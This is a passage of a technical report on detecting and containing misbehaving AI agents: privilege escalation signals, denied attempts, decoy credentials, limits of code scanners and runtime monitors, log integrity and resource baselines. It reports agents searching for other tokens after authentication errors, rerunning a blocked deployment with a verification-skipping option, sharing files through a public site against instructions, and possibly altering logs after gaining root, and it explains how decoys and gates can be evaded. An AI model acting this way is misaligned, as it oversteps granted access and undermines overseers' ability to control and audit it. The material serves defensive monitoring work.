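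| Signal | Sensor | Harmless lookalike | Separating fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new privileged container | Control-plane log, system calls | An administrator installs monitoring software on the cluster | The requester, and an approved image |
| Unusual use of a service account | Control-plane log | A new agent's first day, or a quarterly job | A deployment record or schedule |
| A chain of delegation | Log of issued tokens | A release system that works through several accounts | The same caller and chain in earlier releases |
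| A new administrator account or role | Control-plane log | The agent sets up access for a new colleague | A request that names the role and recipient |
| A token with more scope than the one issued | Identity provider's and application's logs | The user approves another permission during the task | An approval by the user before the first use |

### A token with too much scope

An application typically recognises an agent by an access token, which identifies the holder and carries a scope, the list of things that the holder may do. Let I be the set of permissions in the token issued for a run and U the set that the agent actually uses. The agent has escalated if

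U ⊄ I,

that is, if it has used at least one permission that the issued token did not contain. This is far easier to check than whether an action was necessary for the task, because both sets are in the logs. The identity provider records I and the application records U, provided that both also record an identifier for the token.

An agent cannot add scope to a signed token without invalidating the signature, so excess scope normally means that the agent has acquired another token. For example, an agent at Anthropic searched configuration files for another token after an authentication error. Excess scope can also be harmless if the user approved an extra permission during the task, in which case the identity provider should have a record of the approval.

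The comparison cannot reveal that the original token is too broad. Researchers at Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached privileged data in a customer's project by exploiting the default permissions of an agent on Google's Vertex AI platform. An agent with such permissions does not need to escalate, so it does not trigger signals that depend on a change of role or token. The comparison also misses permitted actions that serve the wrong person, such as the smart-home agent opening the door for a guest.

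### Google's detectors for agents

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a commercial service for agents running on Google's platform. Some of its detectors monitor processes in the agent's container, much as AgentSpy does, while others read the cloud's audit logs.

The process detectors are narrower than AgentSpy's rules on privileges. Three look for attempts to exploit particular published flaws, two in sudo and one in polkit, a Linux service that lets ordinary programs request privileged operations. Another looks for known methods of escaping a container. Their alerts give the analyst a specific explanation and should seldom be false, but they will miss unknown flaws. AgentSpy's rule responds to the call that changes a process's privileges, whatever led to it, so it can catch unfamiliar methods but can also flag legitimate changes. Both approaches may miss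 an exploit of a kernel flaw, which may change a process's identity without the usual call. A sensor can sometimes detect such a change by comparing the identity recorded on one event with that on the next.

Some of Google's detectors suit certain agents better than others. One reports any compiler launched in the container, and another reports a shell started by a program that does not normally start one. Both alerts would be worth investigating for an agent that answers questions about invoices, but a coding agent compiles programs as part of its job. AgentSpy handles such differences with an allow list for each task, whereas the meaning of a compiler alert from Google's service depends on the agent's purpose.

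According to Google Cloud, the process that collects events can take up to a minute to start. That is a long time for an agent that starts afresh for each task, because the median task took only 103 seconds with one of the models that Bühler and colleagues tested. Google's service also keeps no data about events that it does not classify as incidents. This protects the customer's privacy but leaves no data for building a baseline or reconstructing an attack that the detectors missed.

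The detectors that read audit logs have no counterpart in AgentSpy, because the events take place at the cloud provider.

| Event under an agent's identity | Google's log | Default severity |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated permission denials across several methods and services | Admin Activity | Medium |
| Looking up its own roles and permissions | Data Access | Low if allowed, high if refused |
| Fetching a service account's token from the metadata server | Agent's runtime log | Low |
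| Creating a token for another service account | Data Access | Low |
| Using delegation to obtain a more privileged account's token | Data Access | Low |
| Granting a sensitive role | Admin Activity | Medium or high, depending on the role |

Most of the token events have low severity, probably because they are so common, although several would be a direct step in an escalation. For example, a program in the cloud gets its own identity's token from an internal address called the metadata server, which many software libraries contact automatically. When an agent fetches a token there, the finding may only reflect poor practice, so Google Cloud tells investigators to look for other findings on the same resource at about the same time, which may indicate malice.

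Google Cloud's *Privilege Escalation* describes a detector that searches Data Access logs for irregular requests to impersonate a service account. It works only if the customer has turned those logs on. A fuller list from Google Cloud adds detectors for grants of the role that lets an agent create tokens for other accounts, with separate findings for grants on a project, a folder and a whole organisation. These can give earlier warning than a detector for the tokens themselves, because the agent has to receive the role before it can use it. A grant at a higher level lets the agent create tokens for more accounts.

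### Denied attempts

When a control refuses an action, the defender learns what the agent was trying to do before it has done any harm. A denial also shows that the action violated a policy somebody had set, whereas the log of a successful file read doesn't show whether the agent should have been allowed to read the file. One of Google's detectors uses this difference when an agent looks up its own permissions. The finding has low severity if the lookup succeeds, because the agent may just be investigating an error, and high severity if the provider refuses it.

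A single denial usually has an ordinary explanation. Anthropic writes that auto mode initially trusts only the working directory and the current repository's configured remote addresses. It blocks agents from pushing code to the company's other repositories or saving files to the team's cloud storage until someone lists those destinations as trusted. A new team could therefore see many denials in its first week from agents doing what it asked. Expired passwords and missing roles also cause such denials.

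Repeated denials strengthen the evidence of privilege escalation only if they have different causes. An agent with an expired token may make the same call 500 times and be refused each time, but those refusals are evidence only of the expired token. Google's detector therefore looks for denials across several methods and services. According to Google Cloud, the finding for ordinary accounts lists up to ten kinds of failed action, each with its service, method, number of attempts and most recent time. An analyst can use this list to tell whether one job is stuck repeating a failed call or an identity is trying many different actions.

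A small calculation shows how much variety adds. Suppose that agents escalate in one run in 1,000. Suppose also that each of several services refuses a request in 30% of harmless runs and in 90% of runs with an escalation, independently of the others. Each service that refuses then multiplies the odds of escalation by 0.9/0.3 = 3, so after refusals from k services

odds = (1/999) × 3<sup>k</sup>.

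One refusal raises the probability that the agent is hostile from 0.1% to 0.3%, and refusals from three services raise it to 2.6%. Further refusals from the same service for the same reason add almost nothing. These rates are invented, but they show why even refusals from several services may justify asking the account's owner about them, as Google recommends, but not automatically concluding that the agent is hostile.

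Auto mode hands the decision to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, whether the agent tried different actions or kept retrying the same one. At Anthropic's measured false-block rate of 0.4%, three independent mistakes on three given actions would happen about once in 16 million times. In practice the mistakes are not independent, because an agent that rewords a harmless command is likely to be wrongly blocked again for the same reason. The limit is still sensible when a person can review the decision. In an automated job with nobody to ask, Anthropic's harness ends the process, so the user loses the whole run to a repeated mistake.

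An agent's behavior after a refusal can reveal more than the number of refusals. When auto mode blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to find a safer approach and not work around the restriction. An agent that asks the user for access, or finishes the rest of the task, has followed that instruction. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent worked around it by rerunning the command with an option that skipped verification. Both commands appear in the trajectory, so a rule could match a refusal followed by an attempt to get the same result another way. Deciding whether two commands have the same intended result may require a second model, however.

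Access denials are most useful if the defender receives them. When an agent intrudes on another organisation's systems, as in the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026, many of the relevant logs belong to the target rather than the agent's operator.

### Planted credentials

A defender can also create a signal by planting a honeytoken, which is a false credential, document or other digital item. It has no legitimate use, so contact with it suggests an intruder. For agents, the defender can create an access token for an account with no permissions and put it among the files that hold real tokens. No task refers to the token and no program uses it, so the defender has the provider raise an alert on any attempt to sign in with it.

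Such a tripwire avoids the main difficulty with the other signals, which is that much legitimate activity resembles escalation. *PHANTOM* (2026), a design for generating decoys, calls any interaction with a genuine decoy an "unambiguous policy violation". It also points out that a stolen decoy still works after it has left the organisation, since an attempt to use it can reveal the thief's infrastructure even if nobody noticed the theft.

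An agent's attempt to use a decoy credential is a stronger sign of privilege escalation than its opening the file that contains it. An agent searching every file for the name of a function may open the decoy file along with thousands of others, and backup programs and virus scanners will open it too. To use the credential, the agent has to take it out of the file and present it to a service. A defender can therefore log reads and raise an alarm for sign-in attempts.

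The distinction between reading a decoy credential and using it matters because real escalation is probably rare. Suppose that agents escalate in one run in 10,000 and use the decoy in half of those cases. For 90% of alerts to be correct, harmless runs can trigger an alert at most about once in 180,000 runs. An alert on use might meet that standard, but an alert on every read is unlikely to on a machine where agents search whole directories. The remaining false alarms should come from a few identifiable sources, such as security scanners that test whether the keys they find still work, or a user who tells an agent to try every credential in a folder. Reviewers can identify the scanner from the sign-in's source address and find the user's instruction in the trajectory.

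Decoy credentials also have to be believable. *PHANTOM* argues that the tools that generate them leave out organisation-specific details found in real credentials, such as naming habits. Automated scanners can then recognise a decoy by its name or by how random its characters are. Poor imitation probably matters less for an overeager agent that tries whatever token it finds after an authentication error than for an intruder who expects traps. In both cases, the absence of an alert is weak evidence that no escalation occurred, because an agent that finds a real credential first doesn't need the decoy.

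Placeholders can also show where stolen data goes. Bühler and colleagues describe SkillDetonate, a tool that tests an agent's skill before anyone installs it. The tool lets the agent open sensitive files but replaces their contents with placeholders, which it tracks through the agent's context, processes and network calls. It reports a leak only when data derived from a placeholder goes to a host outside a trusted list, so an agent that just opens a file by accident causes no alarm.

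## What can and cannot be decided about generated code

All of these signals appear only once a program is running. Scanning generated code beforehand is useful and safer, because a program that would open a private key or contact an unlisted host can be rejected before it runs. However, no scanner can be right about every program, however well it is engineered. A monitor that watches the program run avoids this problem but has other limits.

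### Rice's theorem

In 1951, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether a script contains the word "curl", which a scanner can always check. But no scanner can determine, for every script, whether it will ever start curl.

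The proof for forbidden actions relies on an older result by Alan Turing, that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will finish. Suppose a procedure D could. Then a program G could take the text of any program and use D to check whether that program finishes when given its own text. G would run forever if D outputs yes and stop if D outputs no. Given its own text, G finishes exactly when D outputs that it doesn't, so D is wrong about G.

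No scanner can always tell whether a program will ever open a certain key. For any program M, we can build a new program that runs M in isolation and then opens the key. The new program opens the key exactly when M finishes, so a scanner that was always right could also be used to tell whether M finishes, which no procedure can do for every M.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a short program that nobody can currently classify as safe or unsafe. It searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which is an open problem. Running it for a million steps without incident doesn't prove that it is safe.

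If a program violates a prohibition by opening the key, the number of steps it takes to do so is a finite proof of the violation. Anyone can check that proof by running the program for that many steps. Some programs that never open the key have no comparable proof that they comply, and adding more rules to the scanner doesn't solve this problem. Pérez-Acle shows that any set of rules that never clears a dangerous program also fails to clear some harmless program about as long as the rules.

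Real computers don't run forever, and a time limit makes the question decidable, because a scanner can run the program in isolation until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct scanner must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs. Scanning a job with a one-hour limit could take about an hour. The trial run would also need the same inputs as the real one, which is difficult if the script downloads a web page that may change in the meantime.

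How often this matters depends on who wrote the code. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that hard cases were rare and came mainly from programs designed to defeat the scanner. Random programs are not much like an agent's scripts, so the result gives no error rate for real scanners. But it suggests a scanner could do well on an agent's ordinary scripts and much worse on a script an attacker has planted in a skill.

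### Checks that remain possible

A scanner can avoid approving dangerous programs if it is allowed to reject some harmless ones. For example, it could reject every script that uses a network library, starts another program or executes text assembled at runtime. This would also reject the bibliography agent's harmless Crossref lookups. The defender can then send rejected scripts to a reviewer or run them in a stricter sandbox.

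Pérez-Acle describes this as a problem of admission. The defender decides which programs the scanner must let through and which it must refuse, and the scanner may do either with the rest. The scanner then needs a list it can check programs against, containing every program it must let through and none that it must refuse. Such a list may be easy to write if the programs that must pass are simple enough, like scripts that only read a table and add up its columns.

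Another option is to limit the language. A query language that can only read one table has no instruction for opening a key, so the defender does not have to check each query for that risk. Fred Schneider's paper on security monitors, *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), also describes proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys a rule. Checking the proof is mechanical, and for some rules a compiler can produce it automatically. Neither method contradicts Rice's theorem, because both exclude some harmless programs. These restrictions would make coding agents considerably less useful, since much of their value comes from being able to run almost any program.

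A tool can also insert checks into a program before it runs. Schneider and a colleague built prototypes for Intel processors and for Java whose added code halts a program when its next instruction would break a rule. The added code tests each relevant step when the program reaches it, as a separate monitor does, so the tool does not have to predict whether the program will ever break a rule.

### What a monitor can enforce

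Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a single run and can only stop it. His answer is that every such rule is a safety property, which means roughly that something bad never happens. More exactly, for every run σ that breaks the rule there must be a step i such that

σ[..i] τ breaks the rule for every continuation τ,

where σ[..i] is the first i steps of the run. There is thus a definite point after which nothing the program does can make the run acceptable, and the monitor has to stop the program before that point.

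| Rule | Safety property? | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| The program never opens this key | Yes | Stop it at the attempt |
| The program uses at most N GPU-seconds | Yes | Stop it before the total passes N |
| The program contacts no outside host after reading customer data | Yes | Stop it at the connection attempt |
| The program eventually releases the GPU | No | Enforce a deadline instead |
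| A confirmation eventually follows every payment | No | Report a missing confirmation when the run ends |
| The program's output reveals nothing about customer data | No | Enforce a stricter rule on sending |

A GPU is a processor suited to the large parallel calculations that AI models need, and a GPU-second is one GPU used for one second. The limit of N GPU-seconds is a safety property because a total that has passed N can't come back down. If a program uses eight GPUs and the monitor reads the meter once a minute, the program can use 480 GPU-seconds between readings, so to enforce the limit the monitor should stop it at N − 480. The monitor also has to stop any child processes still using the GPUs.

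A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties because it cannot stop the quantity they limit from increasing. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. Waiting time keeps increasing even if the monitor halts the program. A limit on GPU-seconds does not have this problem, because the count stops when the program loses the GPU.

The rule "eventually releases the GPU" fails for a more basic reason. However long a program has held the GPU, it might still release the GPU in the next second, so it never reaches a point where it has broken the rule. A defender can instead require the program to release the GPU within ten minutes of its last calculation. The monitor can enforce this by terminating the program, but it will also terminate a program that was about to start its next calculation in the eleventh minute.

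Bühler and colleagues make a similar distinction between prohibitions and obligations. One system call is enough to show that a run broke a prohibition, but a failure to meet an obligation is only certain once the run ends. AgentSpy therefore raises alerts for prohibitions and gives scores for obligations, such as the share of a skill's files that the agent used. In 15 of the 88 combinations of task and model that passed every test, the reviewers found at least one run that reached its result without the skill's guidance. Such findings are useful for judging an agent's reliability, but a monitor could not have enforced the guidance by stopping the run.

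*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's analysis to gates that approve or block an agent's tool calls. What such a gate can enforce depends partly on whether an action can be undone. For example, a rule might require an agent to send a confirmation after each payment. A gate that allows a payment cannot take the money back if no confirmation follows, but blocking the payment would also stop agents that would have confirmed it. Holding the payment until the agent sends the confirmation would enforce the rule, but many agents need the result of the payment before they can confirm it.

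Information flow is harder still, because it depends on what the program would have done with different data. Suppose an agent reads a customer's file and then posts the word "done" on a public website. The post reveals nothing about the customer if the agent would have posted "done" whatever the file contained, but if it would have posted "failed" for any customer with debts, the post reveals that this customer has none. A monitor that observes only the actual run can't distinguish these cases.

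Monitors said to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and stops the program if it tries to send anything in the second state. Basin et al. (2012) note that access rules based on a program's history are safety properties in general. However, Schneider's rule would stop the bibliography agent, which has to read the bibliography before it can look up the titles. The rule also works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may be hard to find.

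Such a rule may work better as an alert than as a block for an agent with many legitimate reasons to send data. The March edition of *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, recommends watching for illogical sequences of tool calls, such as a database read followed immediately by a call to an outside service. But whether a sequence is illogical depends on the task.

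### The same system calls in two tasks

Consider two requests to the same agent. In task A, the user writes, "Send the September invoices to our accountants through their website." In task B, the user writes, "Check the September invoices for arithmetic errors." For task B, the agent decides to use a checking tool on the accountants' website and uploads the invoices there. Nobody has authorised it to share them. Both tasks produce the same calls, shown here in simplified form:

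```
open     invoices/september.csv, for reading     succeeded
connect  accountants.example, port 443           succeeded
send     48 kilobytes                            succeeded
```

The upload is authorised in task A and unauthorised in task B. Suppose that a monitor receives only the system calls and raises an alert on this sequence with probability a. Its false alarm rate for task A is then a, and its rate of missed detections for task B is 1 − a. The two always add up to 1:

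a + (1 − a) = 1.

Adjusting the threshold only trades one error for the other, and a more powerful model would do no better with the same input. Ray states the general result for detectors whose decisions don't affect the agent's later behaviour. For given information, each rate of missed detections has a lowest possible false alarm rate, which no combination of detectors can improve on without further information.

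Here the monitor lacks the task's scope. If it also receives the request, it can allow the upload in task A and raise an alert in task B. AgentSpy's four missed attacks are a real example of this problem, because adding a Git address is normal in some tasks and harmful in others. A defender can write down the scope before the run by extending AgentSpy's allow lists to cover accounts, permissions and any spending limit.

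Many requests are too vague for such a list. "Sort out the September invoices with the accountants" might or might not authorise the upload, and a second model would have to guess or ask the user. Ray treats these judgements as scores with measurable error rates, unlike facts such as a payment's amount. A mathematical guarantee that a gate enforces a rule therefore holds only as far as the judgements behind it are correct.

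The scope also has to come from someone entitled to set it. The monitor should not add an upload to the list just because the agent read on a web page or in a tool's output that the upload was authorised. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a test in which Mandiant's testers manipulated a company's assistant into copying private code to an outside account on an approved website, using permissions the assistant legitimately held. A list of hosts is too coarse for a website with many customers, so the scope should also name the permitted accounts.

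### Gaps in a machine's records

Even a monitor that has the task's scope may lack data about part of the run. For example, an agent can ask a company's build service to compile and test a program. The work then happens on the service's machines, and the sensors on the agent's machine record one connection to an approved host. If the job also reads a password from the service's storage, that read appears only in the service's logs.

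The defender can collect those logs, attach the run's identifier to each request and give the agent's account on the service only the permissions the task needs. Help Net Security lists calls between applications, application activity and access to sensitive assets among the records defenders should collect. The defender can't do the same with a stranger's service. Bühler and colleagues describe a case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which several agents building a spreadsheet were told to use only local files. A fault prevented them from reading each other's files, so they exchanged the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting site. A defender who can't obtain a site's logs should block the site unless the task requires it.

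When people and agents share a credential, the service's log can't distinguish between them. If five agents and a developer use the same key, the company also can't revoke one agent's access without cutting off the other five users. The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an intruder who hijacked a developer's session with a coding assistant and used it to spread a worm through about 100 internal code repositories. A log that recorded only the developer's identity would not show whether the developer, the assistant or the intruder took each action.

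If each agent has its own identity and each run gets a short-lived credential, the company can revoke one credential while the other agents keep working. Mandiant calls for clear identities and for isolating credentials on developers' machines so that extensions can't read them. Separate identities are of little use if one agent can read and use another's key. Restricting each credential to one machine reduces that risk further.

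Once an agent has full control (root) of a machine, the machine's records become doubtful. Schneider's result assumes that the monitor receives a correct and complete account of the program's steps and that the program cannot alter the monitor. An agent with root may be able to break both conditions by changing the log or the software that writes it. A lack of alerts after that point is therefore not evidence that the agent did nothing wrong.

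The defender can prepare for this by sending each entry immediately to another machine, where the agent's account can neither log in nor change stored entries. Entries that arrived before the agent took control remain trustworthy, but later ones do not, however safely they are stored, because they come from a machine the agent controls. The investigator therefore has to establish when the agent took control. If the sensor sends entries in batches every ten seconds, up to ten seconds of evidence can be lost, possibly including the moment of takeover.

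An investigator can check a machine's own logs against sensors outside it. If a network sensor on the host counts two gigabytes leaving a virtual machine whose log lists no connections, the log is incomplete or false. A sensor that stops sending entries should also raise an alert, although a crash or a network fault is a more common cause than tampering. After a confirmed takeover, the defender should rebuild the machine from a clean copy and replace every credential on it, since the local records can't show which ones the agent read.

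### Alerts that come after the harm

A monitor that only records events reports a forbidden call after the program has made it, so even a correct alert can arrive too late. In the tampered citation skill, the same curl process opened the private key and sent it out, probably within a second. An analyst who responds ten minutes later cannot prevent the upload. The alert is still useful because the analyst can replace the key before anyone uses it.

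An alert prevents harm only if

detection delay + response time < time from the forbidden call to the harm.

The same response time can be adequate for one rule and useless for another. When a program deletes the only copy of a file, the right-hand side is zero, because the forbidden call is itself the harm. But if an unauthorised job would occupy a GPU for a week, an analyst who stops it after an hour prevents more than 99% of the use.

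The defender can gain time by alerting at an earlier step, such as when an agent starts searching for credentials rather than when it opens one. Earlier steps are more often harmless, so this produces more false alarms. Automatic responses are faster than an analyst, but a program can still act for a short time between the alert and being stopped. If a single call can do the harm, the defender has to decide whether to allow it before it takes effect.

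### Blocking compared with watching

A control that blocks an action has to do so before the action takes place, using only the information available then. With monitoring, an analyst can use the rest of the run to interpret an ambiguous step. A mistaken block can also prevent the agent from finishing its work, while a mistaken alert takes up a reviewer's time.

A blocking decision can only be as sophisticated as the available time allows. If a second model takes half a second to judge each tool call, it adds 100 seconds to a run of 200 calls, which many users would accept. But a single script can make thousands of system calls per second, and pausing each one for half a second would make the script unusable. Blocking system calls therefore depends on simple rules about files, hosts and permissions. The second model can examine selected records afterwards.

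Blocking also changes what the agent does next, since a refused agent may try another route to the same result. Ray shows that error rates measured on runs without a gate may therefore fail to predict what happens with one. Suppose that a gate blocks 90% of dangerous actions in a set of old logs. If agents respond to each block by trying again, and each new attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, then

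1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41%

of agents that make up to five attempts will succeed. Agents that give up after the first refusal would succeed only 10% of the time. To find out which is closer to the truth, the defender has to test the agents with the gate switched on.

The choice also depends on the purpose of the run. A company deciding whether to install an unfamiliar skill can watch it run to the end on a disposable machine that holds only fake credentials. That would be reckless on a developer's own computer, which holds real keys. There, the defender can block actions that are clearly outside the task and hard to undo, such as sending out a private key, and let a person review ambiguous actions that are easy to reverse. An ambiguous action that cannot be reversed, such as a large payment to a new recipient, should wait for the user's approval.

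## Measured resource use and the setting of alarms

A monitor can enforce a limit on GPU-seconds or dollars, but someone has to choose the limit. If it is too low, the monitor interrupts ordinary work, and if it is too high, a runaway program can waste a lot before anyone notices. Choosing well requires measurements of what agents consume during normal operation. The available measurements come mainly from coding tasks, and they show consumption so uneven that many simple alarms would work badly.

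### What coding agents consume

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as AgentSight, measured the load that an agent puts on its machine. The researchers ran Claude Code on real software problems, each in its own container without resource limits, and recorded processor and memory use once a second. The 144 "tasks" in the study are runs on 111 distinct problems. The model GLM-4.7-Flash attempted all 111, and Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 33 of them.

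| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs | 33 | 111 |
| Mean duration | 5.8 minutes | 10.8 minutes |
| Mean processor use, as a share of one core | 13.2% | 7.6% |
| Mean memory early in the run | 183 MB | 188 MB |
| Memory bursts above 300 MB that fell within tool calls | 98.5% | 67.3% |
| Runs with repeated test commands | 85% | 97% |

The harness steadily uses about 185 MB of memory. When the agent runs tests or installs a package, memory use typically rises to between 500 MB and 2 GB, or as much as 4 GB in the heaviest tasks, then falls back after a second or two. In the most extreme run, on a medical imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB against an average of 264 MB. The study's headline peak-to-average ratio of 15.4 comes from that run and isn't typical, but it is far above the ratios of 1 to 3 that the study gives for conventional cloud workloads.

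The processor is mostly idle because the agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in production. They examined 100 agent sandboxes on a commercial platform over an eight-hour workday and found long idle periods with short bursts of activity. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that DeepSeek can fit up to 3,200 containers on one machine because they are mostly idle, although its platform serves training and evaluation rather than customers.

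Peak memory varied about 20-fold across tasks in *AgentCgroup*, from 197 MB to 4 GB. It depended on what a command did and hardly at all on the length of the conversation. Git commands added 13.5 MB on average, while one test-suite command in twenty added more than 518 MB with Haiku. A monitor that detects only that the agent used its shell therefore can't predict memory use.

To see how much runs vary, Zheng and colleagues gave the agent the same task three times. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, so the longest took 1.8 times as long as the shortest, and each produced a different solution. This test is very small and concerns time, not memory. The study covers only one harness, one collection of coding problems and one machine, so its figures would be a poor baseline for an agent that reconciles invoices.

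Elapsed time is also a weak baseline because a run may be slow only because other sandboxes on the same machine are busy. *TideSand* (2026) describes how sandboxes that share a machine compete for its processors and memory, which changes how long tool calls take. Processor seconds are a better measure of what the agent itself consumed, since they don't include time spent waiting for a free core.

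### Short peaks and repeated commands

Many monitoring systems store one average per minute. Suppose that memory jumps from a baseline of 230 MB to 4,060 MB for two seconds and then falls back. The average for that minute is

(2 × 4,060 + 58 × 230) / 60 ≈ 358 MB.

An alarm set at 1 GB would not fire, even though the program briefly needed 4 GB. Taking a single reading each minute instead would catch the peak only about one time in 30. Park and colleagues used production samples taken a minute apart, which probably understate bursts this short.

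Averaging does no harm when looking for sustained overuse, because a two-second test doesn't need an alert. But finding out whether a machine nearly ran out of memory requires the maximum. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the Linux kernel's reference documentation, describes a file called `memory.peak` that holds each control group's highest memory use since the group's creation or the last reset. A monitor that reads and resets this file once a minute will catch the two-second peak. The kernel also keeps a running total of processor time, so infrequent readings miss none of it.

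The memory figure includes file contents that the kernel has cached for speed. An agent that searches a large repository can therefore raise the figure even though no program needs the memory. The kernel reports cached files separately, and an alarm should normally leave them out.

Repeated commands are not a reliable sign of a fault, because agents also repeat commands in ordinary runs. Zheng and colleagues found at least three consecutive shell calls running the same test command in 28 of 33 runs with Haiku and 108 of 111 with GLM. One series with GLM contained 56 repeats. An alarm set to fire whenever an agent runs one command three times, in order to catch loops like the faulty search in AgentSight, would have fired in 94% of these ordinary runs.

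Most of this repetition is probably normal programming, in which the agent changes the code, runs the tests and changes the code again. A better rule would flag a command that repeats with the same error when no file has changed in between. That would catch the faulty search and ignore most test loops. It would still flag an agent that keeps checking whether a remote build has finished, so a defender might set a higher limit for such status checks.

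### Fixed caps and limits per tool call

The simplest control is a fixed cap on the whole container, but short peaks make it hard to set. Zheng and colleagues estimate that reserving enough memory for the peak wastes over 90% of it, because demand is at its peak less than 2% of the time. If the cap is close to the average, the kernel kills ordinary test runs. Repeated tests also left up to 502 MB unreleased, so a cap that suits the first attempt may be too low for the fifth.

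Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured the drawbacks of strict resource caps. The company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks with recommended resources for each task, under six resource settings.

| Limit at which the system killed a container | Infrastructure errors |
|---|---:|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% |
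| No limit | 0.5% |

Strict enforcement of the resource limit accounts for roughly five percentage points of the error rate, since the errors that remained without a limit must have had other causes. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount did not measurably improve the agent's success rate, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit raised success by almost another four points, because the agent could then use methods that needed more resources, such as installing large software packages.

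Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit above which a process is killed. The factor of three worked for this benchmark, and the company advises recalibrating it for others. Calibration is harder in a workplace because a developer's request does not come with a recommended amount of memory.

Separate limits for each tool call fit the measurements better. The *AgentCgroup* prototype puts each shell command into its own control group, records its peak memory and duration, and removes the group when the command ends. A Git command can then have a much lower limit than a test suite. Removing the groups also helps with monitoring, because Linux will not remove a group that still has a running process in it. A leftover group therefore shows that the command started something in the background.

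The prototype also lets the agent declare before a call whether it expects to need a lot of memory. This can help a machine share memory among legitimate jobs, but it is weak protection against misconduct because an agent following a planted instruction could declare a high need for any program. A defender could let the declaration adjust the memory limit within a set range and record the declaration alongside actual use.

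### Cumulative budgets

An agent can stay within the limit on every call and still consume far too much over a thousand calls. A cumulative budget adds up consumption over a run, a day or a project. For tokens, the sum has four parts, which *FlowPlan* (2026) lists as uncached input, input written to the cache, input read from the cache, and output. Providers charge different prices for them, so the cost of a run is

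cost = p<sub>in</sub>n<sub>in</sub> + p<sub>write</sub>n<sub>write</sub> + p<sub>read</sub>n<sub>read</sub> + p<sub>out</sub>n<sub>out</sub>,

where each n is a number of tokens and each p is its price.

A token count alone can be a misleading measure of what a run costs, because some tokens are priced higher than others. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) broke down the cost of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reading earlier conversation from the cache was the largest part of the bill, even though those tokens were the cheapest, because the agent reread so much. A run that writes long programs can cost more than one with the same token total that mostly rereads its history. The total also has to include model calls by sub-agents and helper stages, which may not appear in the agent's main conversation.

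For other paid services, counting calls is not enough if one call costs a cent and another costs a hundred dollars. The gate has to check the price before the call, and it has to reserve the money as well. Suppose an agent has spent $9.50 of a $10 budget and five sub-agents each want to make a 40-cent call at the same moment. If each of them checks only the money already spent, all five calls go through and the total reaches $11.50. The gate should allow a call only if

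spent + reserved + maximum price of the call ≤ budget.

With this rule, the first call reserves 40 cents and the other four have to wait. When the provider reports the actual price, the gate releases the unused part of the reservation. If no maximum price is available for a service, the defender can require approval for each call.

A budget for each run doesn't limit an agent's total use if the agent can start more runs. Huang and colleagues explain that DeepSeek's platform handles this with nested projects. An agent can create a subproject and give it part of the agent's quota, but the subproject can't exceed its parent's limits. A company could apply the same idea to spending by placing every run under a daily limit for the user and a monthly limit for the department.

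### Comparing a run with similar tasks

Token use varies widely between runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 programming problems. On average, the largest of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the smallest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, ran each task ten times with Claude Code and found that the largest run typically used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the smallest. On one task, the ten runs ranged from 1.4 million to 10.6 million input tokens. The extremes of ten runs will usually lie further apart than the extremes of four, so the higher typical ratio does not mean that Claude Code is less consistent.

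High token use is often a sign that an agent is stuck. In the measurements by Bai and colleagues, agents in high-token runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, and these runs were not reliably more accurate. Models also generally used more tokens on problems they all failed than on those they all solved. A token alarm would therefore mostly be set off by agents making no progress. A stuck agent may well be worth an alert, but an analyst should not start by suspecting an intrusion.

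Asking the agent beforehand to estimate its token use helps only a little. The correlation between predicted and actual tokens was at most 0.39, and every model tended to predict too few. Human estimates of difficulty were not much better. Of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour.

Past runs are a more promising guide if the tasks are really similar. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, so a model update can make a baseline obsolete. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) found that agents can also use far more tokens in less common programming languages, partly because they struggle with the syntax. In Trivedi and Schmitt's tests, tidy code reduced token use by only 7 to 8%. This is much smaller than the differences between repeated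 runs, so there is little reason to set separate baselines for tidy and untidy code.

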